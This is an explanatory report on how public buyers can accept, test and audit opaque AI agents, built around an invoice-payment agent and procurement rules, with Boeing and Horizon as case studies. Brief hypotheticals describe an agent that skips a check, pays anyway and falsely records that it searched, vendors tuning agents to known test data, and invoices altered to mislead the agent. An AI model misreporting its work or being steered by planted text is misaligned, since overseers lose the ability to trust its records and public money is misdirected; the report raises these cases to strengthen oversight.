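# Acceptance testing and audit of opaque multi-step AI systems in public procurement

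## What is an opaque AI agent, and what does it mean to bound its behaviour?

In acceptance testing, the buyer checks a delivery against the contract and decides whether to accept it. For most goods, the buyer can look inside or rely on someone who has. Governments now also buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose those steps as they go. The buyer usually cannot inspect how such a system reaches its result. Auditors, who examine a supplier's records, systems or staff, face the same problem after delivery.

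US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases in four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services rather than products. The vendor supplies the capability month by month, and commercial developers keep changing it, so an agency cannot assume, as it could with a truck, that software the vendor runs remotely will stay the same after it passes inspection.

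### From model to agent

Such a system is built around a model, a network of numerical values (weights) that a developer has trained to produce text. On its own, a model answers a question in one pass, whereas an agent works towards a goal over many steps, in which it gathers what it needs, takes an action, receives the result and adjusts. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) explains that the model needs a scaffold to do this, which is the surrounding software that supplies memory, tools and a rule for when to continue or stop.

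Tools are functions that the scaffold can run. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, distinguishes tools that gather information, such as reading an email, from tools with side effects, such as executing a bank transfer. The model only writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes how the scaffold then intercepts the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

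Suppose a public agency receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year and buys an agent to check them and release the payments. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and each tool call with its result counts as one step. Here is a run on an invoice for 120 office chairs at $310 each, $37,200 in all.

- **Steps 1 to 3, the invoice.** The agent opens the file, extracts the quantities and prices, and looks up the supplier in the agency's register.
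- **Steps 4 to 8, the contract.** A search on the contract number returns nothing, because the supplier has dropped a digit. A search on the supplier's name returns two contracts. The agent opens both, selects the one that covers chairs, and confirms that enough money remains on it.
- **Steps 9 to 13, delivery.** The main warehouse has two delivery notes, for 80 chairs and for 30, which leaves the count ten short. The agent searches the agency's other sites and finds a note for the last ten at a branch office.
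- **Steps 14 to 17, safeguards.** The agent compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the register, looks for an earlier payment of the same invoice, checks that the supplier is not under suspension, and looks up the approval rule for this amount.
- **Steps 18 to 20, the decision.** The agent calls the payment tool, retrieves a confirmation number, and files a note giving its reasons. Without the third delivery note, step 18 should have been a refusal.

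The trace is the record of all this, including every call, every result and any reasoning the model wrote. Only step 18 moves money. An official who sees only the payment can confirm that $37,200 was the right sum, but cannot tell whether the agent found the ten chairs at the branch office or skipped the search and paid anyway. If goods on the next invoice really were missing, an agent that skipped the search would pay for them too.

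### Who can see what

That single run involves several organisations. The table shows a typical arrangement, though one company may fill more than one role.

| Party | Part in the invoice agent | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and releases new versions | Weights, training methods, its own test results | The agency's records and the purpose of the task |
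| Cloud host | Runs the model on its servers | Traffic, faults, the version in service | How the agency uses the results |
| Integrator | Builds the scaffold and connects the tools | Scaffold code, its own instructions, traces | Weights, and instructions that others have added |
| Prime contractor | Signs the contract and answers for the result | Test reports and whatever its subcontractors pass on | Changes that a supplier has not announced |
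| Agency | Supplies the invoices and the money | Its own records, the payments, and as much of the trace as the contract secures | Most of what lies further up the chain |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, made similar distinctions in a draft contract clause of June 2026. As the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft defined four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It still mentions the four roles but no longer defines them, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

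Knowledge of the system's weaknesses often fails to reach the parties in this chain who need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the firms adapting a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they customise it for the settings in which harm occurs. Users understand the work best but may not know about faults found further up the chain. In the invoice example, the agency's clerks know that suppliers drop digits from contract numbers, and the developer may know that its model tends to fill such gaps with a plausible guess. Unless they share what they know, neither sees the risk. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly notes that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, even though a change in one component can alter how the others operate.

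System prompts, for example, are standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types, and they can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Several companies in a chain may each add their own, and each can see only what it added, according to *Position is Power* (2025). So the integrator of the invoice agent could hand over every instruction it has written, and the agency might still lack the full set.

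### Three sources of opacity

A supplier or a system is opaque when the buyer cannot inspect its internal steps or cannot interpret them. The causes are legal, technical and organisational, and distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ.

Legal opacity comes from trade secrets and commercial terms. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), customers typically reach a proprietary model through a restricted interface or an exclusive partnership, sending text in and getting text back. GSA's June draft stated that a contractor need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Under the final clause, the contractor keeps ownership of the underlying model and the government owns "Government Data", which includes the system's outputs. However, the definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs, as Mondaq reports. An agency could own every payment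 decision its agent produces but not the trace behind it, and would need a separate right of access to see that trace.

Technical opacity would remain even without any secrecy. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as a list of rules, the way a programmer can read ordinary payment software and find the line that compares two bank accounts. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Where a system works through intermediate steps, GSA's clause requires the contractor to supply a summary of the steps the system records, but specifies that this does not extend to an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. In the chairs example, the agency could learn that the agent searched the branch offices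 at step 12, but not why, or whether it would search again next time.

Organisational opacity arises even among willing parties. Model providers regularly release new versions, change configurations and retire old products, and a contractor that builds on another company's model may have to rely on the provider to learn of these changes. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor can still be responsible for meeting the clause. The June draft raises another difficulty, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, because some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not even know that they are supporting a federal one. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a developer that must explain each of its system's predictions but cannot probe the models it has bought.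 The developer has to build its explanations from those of other companies, and its explanations become less dependable as the supply chain lengthens.

A better contract can reduce legal opacity, and duties to notify and to pass on information can reduce organisational opacity, but neither does much to reduce technical opacity. Even with full access to the weights of its invoice agent, an agency could not work out from them what the agent will do with the next invoice. It has to rely on evidence of the agent's behaviour, which requires a precise statement of the behaviour it is buying.

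### Bounded behaviour as a claim with four parts

An agent's behaviour is bounded if it stays within a stated limit, under stated conditions, with a stated failure rate and a stated confidence. The limit defines what counts as a failure. The conditions fix the agent's version, the tools it can use and the inputs it will receive. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the buyer will tolerate a breach. The confidence describes the strength of the evidence. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true failure rate exceeded the tolerated one would pass the test no more than 5% of the time.

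An accuracy claim for the invoice agent could read:

> When version 2.3 of the agent processes invoices of up to $100,000 drawn at random from the agency's normal intake, its decision to release or refuse payment matches that of two experienced payment officers checking the file in at least 98% of runs, with 95% confidence.

A claim about a forbidden action needs different terms:

> On a set of invoices that includes some altered to mislead the agent, version 2.3 sends money to a bank account missing from the supplier register in at most one run in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

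The rates differ because some errors do more harm than others. Over 40,000 invoices a year, a 2% error rate means 800 wrong decisions, many of them refusals that a clerk can correct the same week. A rate of one run in 10,000 means four payments to an unknown account, and that money may never be recovered. Showing that a system meets the stricter rate also takes far more test runs.

The conditions also differ, which leaves the forbidden-action claim with a weakness that more testing cannot remove. Ordinary invoices change little from month to month, so a random sample of them is a fair guide to next month's. But a fraudster who finds one wording that fools the agent will keep using it, and the failure rate among that person's invoices could be close to 100%. The claimed rate holds only for the altered invoices that the agency's testers thought of, and for attackers who use similar ones.

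Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable only if four things are specified before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's assurance that a person approves every external email is replaced with a narrower claim that can be checked, namely that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a particular policy. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A claim is undecidable when a necessary record is missing and no proven violation already contradicts the claim.

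Zhao's kind of claim covers every action in a past period, so one proven violation contradicts it, and Zhao leaves sampling aside. An acceptance test uses a sample of runs to predict future runs, so its claim needs a failure rate and a confidence level. Naming the records and their writers in advance, as Zhao does, also works well for acceptance tests. For the forbidden-action claim, the payment system's own log is better evidence than the agent's note at step 20, because the agent does not write the log.

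Buyers who leave out the limit have little to enforce. Maven is a programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the capability quickly. The officials then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are adding performance requirements before they award the follow-on contracts.

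### Why general-purpose systems make the conditions hard to state

The conditions are the most difficult of the four parts. For a narrow system, the buyer can at least name the conditions that matter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Its officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and that they expected accuracy problems with images from regions unlike those in the training data. A tester can specify and vary both region and building type.

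General-purpose agents, by contrast, handle a wide range of tasks that users describe in everyday language, according to *Sapien*. A clerk might type "pay this one, and chase the supplier about the missing chairs", which gives the invoice agent a second task that no one tested. The invoices also vary. They come as scans, in several languages, with covering letters attached, and any of that text can influence what the model does next. Many scaffolds also keep notes from one session to the next, so the 5,000th run may depend on something the agent stored during the 12th, whereas tests often start with an empty memory.

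Sometimes a buyer receives an AI system without having had a chance to set conditions for it. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, it also received a customer-service chatbot, which the vendor had offered as an extra and GSA had not required. Agencies also cannot rely on a standard test. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because the services are so varied and complex.

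The practical solution is probably to narrow the conditions until the agency can write them down: one type of invoice, a fixed list of tools, no free-text requests from staff, and a memory that the scaffold clears after each run. The agency loses some of the versatility it paid for, but it gets a claim that a test can support or refute.

### Acceptance, audit and authorisation

Three official judgements can rest on such claims. They have different owners and answer different questions.

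Acceptance is the buyer's decision, under the contract, on whether the contractor has supplied what it promised. The buyer decides at delivery, usually through a contracting officer or a delegate, using the acceptance test and any other evidence the contract specifies. Acceptance narrows the buyer's later remedies, so the claims it relies on need to be precise.

Authorisation to operate is a signed decision by the official accountable for the risk of running a system on government networks. The official considers evidence about the system's security and the consequences of failure, and decides whether the agency can accept the risk. An invoice agent could meet every term of its contract and still be refused authorisation, for instance because its connection to the payment system exposes other accounts. According to GAO, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget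 office, calls for this authorisation before deployment. The same guidance encourages agencies to test before they award a contract and throughout the life of the system.

An audit usually comes later and can be repeated. The auditor, who may work for the agency or for an outside body, examines records of what the agent and its suppliers did and reaches a finding, but others decide what to do about it. For example, an audit in March might show that the agent paid three invoices without a delivery note in January, long after the agency had accepted the system and an official had authorised it.

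Some of the government's powers do not depend on any of these judgements. GSA's clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time, as FedScoop reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The agency could therefore switch off the invoice agent on the day of the audit finding. Whether it could also recover the three January payments from the contractor would depend largely on the claim it had accepted at delivery.

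## How have public buyers checked contractors whose work they could not watch?

Governments bought things they could not fully inspect long before they bought AI. An army cannot fire every shell it orders, and a navy cannot cut open a finished hull to examine the welds. Public buyers have generally used two strategies. One is to inspect the product by measuring it, running it or using up a sample, and to compare the results with the contract. The other is to inspect the process by checking that the contractor's welders are qualified, its gauges accurate and its records complete, and to infer that work done this way is sound.

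Product inspection suits goods whose defects can be found in the finished item, provided that testing costs less than the failures it prevents. It requires no access to the factory. Process inspection suits goods whose defects stay hidden or that testing would destroy. It is less direct, since a qualified welder can still make a bad weld, and it requires the contractor to let inspectors in. Large purchases usually combine the two.

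### The US quality rules

Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, provides for both strategies. The council that writes the FAR posted a new version of Part 46 on 21 August 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Agencies adopt such texts as "class deviations", authorised departures from the codified rules. Nearly all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

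The formal rulemaking is unfinished. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* lists the 20 parts in the June 2026 proposals, and Part 46 is not among them. It was also missing from the 16 parts in the September round. In November a White House budget official said the overhaul was still "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

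The new Part 46 keeps most of the old framework. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, by the Commerce Department's procurement chief, Bradley, describes it as updated "for clarity and usability". But a law firm's line-by-line comparison, Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025), shows that the council removed a list of contractor responsibilities, including ensuring that component suppliers have acceptable quality control. An agency that wants its AI integrator to answer for the model developer's quality control should therefore write that duty into the contract.

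The official text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, sorts purchases into four categories.

| Category | When it applies | Who checks before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Products and services of the kind sold on the open market | The contractor, under its existing quality system |
| Small purchases | Contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, usually $350,000 | The contractor, unless the contracting officer sees a need for government testing |
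| Standard inspection | Most larger non-commercial purchases | The contractor inspects and keeps records, and the government may inspect at any stage |
| Higher-level requirements | Complex or critical items | The contractor follows a named quality standard, such as ISO 9001, and the government can check that it does |

Under these rules, an item is complex if some of its quality characteristics are "not wholly visible in the end item". The contractor must then establish conformity in stages, through tests and controls during purchasing, manufacture and operation. An item is critical if its failure could injure people or jeopardise a vital agency mission.

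The invoice agent counts as complex, because nobody can tell from a finished payment whether it looked for the missing chairs. If the vendor sells much the same agent to private companies, it also counts as commercial, and for commercial services the government "must rely on the contractor" for all inspection and testing before delivery. The commercial rule will probably prevail in practice, because it rests on a statute. It grew out of the government's move in the 1990s away from writing its own specifications. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contract Quality Requirements* (1997), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, set out a preference for commercial quality requirements over federal or military ones.

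The restriction ends when the contractor offers the goods or services for acceptance. Part 46 requires agencies to ensure that no contract prevents the government from inspecting, so the agency can still run its own acceptance test on the invoice agent. The agency is much less likely to see how the vendor built and checked the invoice agent.

If losses from a defect would be small, or the contractor has a good record, the contracting officer can accept a certificate of conformance, the contractor's signed statement that the goods meet the contract, instead of an inspection at the contractor's premises. The government still has the right to inspect the goods after accepting a certificate.

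### First articles and final acceptance

In first article testing, the contractor makes one or a few units before full production, and either the contractor or the government tests them against the contract. *Subpart 9.3* (2026) of the FAR suggests this when the contractor has not supplied the product before, when its processes or specifications have changed, or when the contract describes the product by its performance. The approved article can then serve as the standard for later units. A contractor that buys materials or starts production before approval normally does so at its own risk, which gives it a reason to get the first unit right.

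All three situations could apply to the invoice agent, and the second would recur with each new model version. However, products normally sold in the commercial market do not usually require first article testing. The contents list from the Department of Energy (2026) shows that the overhauled Part 9 keeps the subpart, including its section on exceptions.

If the goods pass, the government accepts them. If they fail, the contracting officer ordinarily gives the contractor a chance to correct them and rejects them if a serious defect remains. The officer can still accept defective goods when economy or urgency justifies it, but must then obtain a price reduction or other consideration. Under conditional acceptance, the government takes the goods, sets a date for the missing work and withholds enough money to cover it. If the government waits too long to reject goods, the law may treat them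 as accepted.

The standard clause for fixed-price supplies, *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026), makes acceptance conclusive except in cases of latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Fraud requires an intent to deceive. A gross mistake amounting to fraud requires no such intent, but the error must be so serious that no responsible contractor would have made it.

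Suppose the agency discovers, six months after acceptance, that the agent skips its search of the branch offices whenever a file is longer than 50 pages. The contractor would argue that any sensible tester would have tried long files, so the defect was not latent. The agency would reply that nobody could have guessed the trigger. If the agency won, the clause would entitle it to a free correction or a partial refund. The agency would have to rely on other terms or other law to recover money the agent had already sent to the wrong suppliers, because the clause does not cover it.

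Most federal AI contracts are for services, and the terms for services differ. The fixed-price services clause, 52.246-4, does not make acceptance conclusive. It lets the government require the contractor to redo a defective service or, if redoing it would not fix the defect, reduce the price. The long-standing commercial terms, in clause 52.212-4, also allow claims after acceptance, but the government must act within a reasonable time after it found or should have found the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially for any reason other than the defect. A vendor that updates its model every month could plausibly argue that such a change has occurred.

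A warranty would avoid much of this dispute, since under Part 46 it generally applies despite acceptance. The case for one is stronger when defects are hard to detect before acceptance and could cause serious harm, and both are true of an agent. But commercial software vendors seldom offer such terms. *A New Path Forward* (Beutel, 2025), a study of how the US government buys AI software, explains that agencies start from the vendor's standard commercial terms, which generally disclaim all warranties. Beutel quotes the terms of Amazon's cloud business, which supplies its services "as is" and caps its liability based on what the customer has paid. Contracting officers are also at a disadvantage in negotiation because they make a large software purchase only every few years, while vendors sell every day.

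### Accepting a lot from a sample

When a contractor delivers thousands of items, the buyer can test some of them and use the results to decide whether to accept them all. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, and the US military spread it through its standard sampling tables. The items arrive in lots, or batches made under the same conditions. The inspector draws a random sample from each lot, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole lot by a rule fixed in advance.

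For a lot of 1,000 radios and a quality limit of 1% defective, a buyer using the usual tables, now in the international standard ISO 2859-1, tests a sample of 80. The buyer accepts the lot if two or fewer of the 80 are defective and otherwise rejects it. The chance of acceptance depends on how many radios in the whole lot are defective.

| Defective radios in the lot of 1,000 | Chance that the buyer accepts the lot |
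|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 65 | 9% |

If both sides regard a lot with 10 defective radios as good, the contractor has a 4% chance of having such a lot rejected because of an unlucky sample. This is called the producer's risk. If they regard a lot with 65 defective radios as unacceptable, the buyer has a 9% chance of accepting it, which is called the consumer's risk. A larger sample can reduce both risks but costs more. With a fixed sample size, a stricter rule lowers the buyer's risk but raises the contractor's. For example, rejecting a lot whenever the sample contains a single defective radio would reject more than half of all lots with only 10 defective radios.

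The plan is weak between those two points. A contractor whose radios are 2% defective, twice the limit, still has almost four in five lots accepted. The standard therefore tightens the rule when two of any five consecutive lots fail, so acceptance depends on the contractor's record as well as the current sample.

Lot sampling does not show why a radio failed, but the buyer does not need to know that to judge a lot of radios. The calculation requires only that the sample be random and that the inspector can recognise a bad radio. The result applies only to the lot sampled, so next month's radios need a new sample unless the factory keeps working the same way.

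### Auditing the contractor's costs

A buyer cannot tell whether the price is fair by inspecting the product. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee, so a contractor that charges idle hours to the contract gets paid for them. Inspecting a finished ship, for example, would not reveal those hours, so the government obtained the right to examine the contractor's books.

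This right rests mainly on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3841 for defence and 41 U.S.C. 4706 for civil agencies. Bradley's memorandum lists both among the statutes the overhaul retains. Both statutes let an agency inspect the plant and audit the records of a contractor whose payment depends on its costs or hours. If the contractor had to certify cost data during price negotiations, the agency can also check whether the data were accurate, complete and current. Auditors compare timesheets with payroll, and invoices for materials with what the contractor charged.

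The right to audit a contractor covers little beyond records of spending. When the Defense Contract Audit Agency demanded the internal audit reports of the shipbuilder Newport News, a federal appeals court held in 1988 that the agency could subpoena factual records of cost but not the company's own assessments of how well it was run. An AI company's internal safety evaluations are more like those assessments than like cost records.

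Commercial purchases are largely exempt from cost audits. A product's price on an open market is evidence that the buyer is paying a fair price, and Congress exempted commercial products and services from the duty to certify cost data. Without cost data to verify, the usual audit clause has little purpose. The exemption also attracts companies that would refuse to reorganise their accounts for one customer. GAO, the congressional auditor, has traditionally kept a right to see records directly related to larger negotiated contracts, including commercial ones, for three years after final payment. But the contractor need not create or keep any record that it would not keep in the ordinary course of business. If the vendor of the invoice agent deletes traces after 30 days, GAO cannot use this right to see them later.

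The commercial exemption makes sense for prices, because competition among vendors gives an agency some assurance that it is not overpaying for the invoice agent. Competition gives much less assurance about what the agent does with long files, and an agency that buys commercially gives up records it might have wanted for checking this.

### Why contractors neglect what buyers cannot measure

Economists call this problem hidden action. The buyer sees only the result, which depends on both the contractor's effort and luck. Economists call the buyer the "principal" and the contractor the "agent", which here does not mean an AI agent. If the price is the same whatever the effort, a contractor interested only in money has no reason to try harder. Tying the price to the result provides a reason, but the contractor then bears the risk of bad luck and will charge for it.

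Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that any additional signal carrying information about effort can improve a contract. This is the economic case for process inspection, since a delivery record or an inspection log can help the buyer distinguish a careless contractor from an unlucky one.

With Paul Milgrom, Holmström then considered contractors with several tasks, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose one task is measurable and the other is not. The buyer can pay a bonus only on the first, and the best bonus rate in their model is:

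> β = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the contractor drops for each unit it adds to the measured task. In the denominator, r is the contractor's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and c is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort rises. Noisy measurement weakens the case for a bonus, as in the simpler model, but the result in the numerator is new.

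For the invoice agent, suppose the measured task is tuning it to process standard invoices correctly, and the unmeasured task is making it search properly when a delivery note is missing. An extra hour of engineering is worth $300 to the agency on the first task and $400 on the second. If each hour added to the first takes half an hour from the second, the agency's net gain is 300 − 0.5 × 400 = $100, and a modest bonus for the first task is worthwhile. If each added hour takes a full hour from the second, the agency loses $100. It then does better with a flat fee, even though it can measure the first task perfectly.

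The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Where work on one helps the other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger. Better reading of scanned documents, for instance, might improve both standard invoices and searches. Contractors also care about their reputation and about doing good work, so in the model they put in some effort without any bonus. The result is still a reason for buyers to be cautious about acceptance tests, because a pass mark is a large bonus on whatever the test measures. Inspecting the process has the same problem, since a contractor can also put its effort into good paperwork.

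### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certifies American aircraft, faces the same problem as public buyers on a larger scale. It cannot check every part of an airliner's design, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the unit with this authority, which had roughly 1,500 employees.

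The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In its first design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees each time it activated. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the figure to about 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did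 not.

The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that Boeing had not shared the result of a 2012 simulator session with the FAA. According to the report, a Boeing test pilot in that session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

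Boeing paid the employees who checked its work for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus aircraft and could measure delays and training costs far more easily than a small loss of safety, which is the imbalance in Holmström and Milgrom's model. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation itself was not necessarily the mistake. Delegation failed on a novel function whose design changed after the FAA had formed its view of the risk.

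### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office bought its Horizon system from ICL, a Fujitsu subsidiary. From 1999, Horizon recorded transactions and produced the accounts in thousands of branches. Independent subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

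During acceptance testing in 1999, the Post Office recorded an incident concerning the integrity of the accounting data that branches sent to its central systems. It accepted Horizon that September, with conditions about fixes and further monitoring, and resumed the national rollout in January 2000. The Post Office had seen the kind of defect that later mattered, but treated it as one the contractor could fix after acceptance.

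The parties had very unequal access to information afterwards. A subpostmaster could print reports from the branch terminal for a limited period, but could not examine the data behind the figures. The Post Office had its own central data, but had to ask Fujitsu for an extract to get the full record of what had happened in a branch, and the contract limited how many extracts it could request in a year. Fujitsu held the complete audit store, its engineers' fault tickets and a Known Error Log, which described bugs and how to deal with them. Its staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office publicly denied for years that this was possible.

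The Post Office had warnings it could have followed up. In 2010 its staff and Fujitsu's discussed a bug that had produced wrong balances at about 60 branches, and recorded in their notes that it could affect legal cases. In 2011 the accountants Ernst & Young urged the Post Office to tighten controls over Fujitsu staff with privileged access. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

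The records came out only because 555 claimants brought a civil case. The Post Office resisted disclosing the Known Error Log, arguing that Fujitsu controlled the log. Once the claimants' expert had the log and the fault tickets, he could match bugs to losses in particular branches. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

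More access alone would not have been enough, because the Post Office had reasons not to look. An adverse finding would have undermined its prosecutions and the debts it was collecting. The subpostmasters had good reason to look but no right to do so. When the agency's invoice agent refuses a payment, the supplier will similarly have money at stake and no access to the trace.

### The assumptions that agents break

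Lot sampling assumes that all the radios come from one process and that a fault in one does not affect the next. Copies of an agent are more alike than any two radios, so testing 80 copies would reveal no more than testing one. A tester can instead sample runs, which vary because each invoice is different, but their failures are not independent in the way that bad solder joints are. If the agent mishandles files longer than 50 pages, it will do so on every long file, and a supplier that starts sending longer files can quickly raise the failure rate.

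First article approval depends on the design staying fixed. When a factory changes its process, the contractor usually knows and the buyer can ask for a new test. The companies behind the invoice agent may make changes without giving notice. The MCAS case shows how much damage one unexamined change can do, even though Boeing had engineers who knew about it.

Every method described here also assumes that someone can recognise a defect on seeing it. An inspector can tell when a radio doesn't work, and an auditor can compare a false timesheet with the payroll. Horizon's errors were harder to recognise because a false shortfall looked exactly like a real one, but Fujitsu's records contained evidence of the difference. For the invoice agent, such evidence may not exist. If the agent skipped a search, paid the right sum anyway and falsely noted that it had searched, an inspector would find nothing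 wrong unless the scaffold had logged every search.

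## What do civil contracts let the buyer test, see and stop?

The contract determines whether the scaffold logs every search and whether the agency may read the log. US civil agencies get most of their AI terms from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells them what their AI contracts must contain, and from GSA's clause, which turns some of those requirements into binding terms. OMB's instructions bind only the agencies, so in a dispute the vendor owes only what it has signed.

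*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-22, set the general rules in April 2025. It applies to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency extends after that date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. AI is the main purpose of the invoice agent, so M-25-22 covers it.

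### Tests before and after award

Before choosing a bidder, agencies must test what bidders offer "to the greatest extent practicable". M-25-22 recommends that agencies use scenarios close to the real operating environment and consider building a test environment on government systems. For the invoice agent, the agency could give three bidders' agents the same 200 past invoices and a dummy payment tool that records payments without making them. Bidders have the most reason to grant access at this stage, since none has won the contract yet.

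After award, the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. M-25-22 sets several conditions for these evaluations:

- The agency uses test data that it has defined itself.
- The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use.
- The vendor must give the agency the access and time to finish the evaluation.
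- If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.
- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures, and cannot stop the agency from disclosing them or the results internally.

Keeping the test data from the vendor is probably the most valuable of these conditions, because a vendor that knows the test invoices can tune the agent to them. This is hard when the vendor hosts the agent, because every test invoice passes through the vendor's servers and the vendor may hold a copy after the first evaluation. OMB's companion memorandum on the use of AI, M-25-21, even lists giving evaluation data to the vendor as one way to test a system whose code the agency cannot access.

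The agency can get around this by running the agent in its own environment, mixing test invoices with ordinary ones so that the vendor cannot pick them out, or writing new ones each time. MeriTalk reports that GSA's clause also bars contractors from training or improving models on government data without authorisation, and test invoices that the agency submits should count as government data.

New test invoices take a lot of staff time to prepare. If the agency prepares 500 every quarter, and two payment officers each spend 15 minutes deciding the right answer for each one, the year's 2,000 invoices take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time officer's working year. M-25-22 doesn't specify the number of tests, the pass mark or who pays for the testing.

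It doesn't define "access" either. To test the agent, and not just the model inside it, the agency needs the deployed version with its scaffold, its tools and a dummy payment system. If a contract promises only "reasonable access", the parties could dispute whether that includes each of these.

M-25-22 also encourages agencies to tie payment to performance, but tells them to consider whether the measures match what they want. Holmström and Milgrom's model shows why the match matters. If the vendor earned a bonus for every invoice the agent settled without a clerk's help, the vendor would gain from an agent that paid when it should have kept searching.

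### Extra duties for high-impact uses

M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in M-25-21, which OMB issued on the same day. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to public programmes and critical government services, human life, public safety and strategic assets. This definition would cover an agent that decides claims for disability benefits, but probably not one that pays for office chairs.

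For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to seek human review and appeal, and consult users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would obstruct critical operations.

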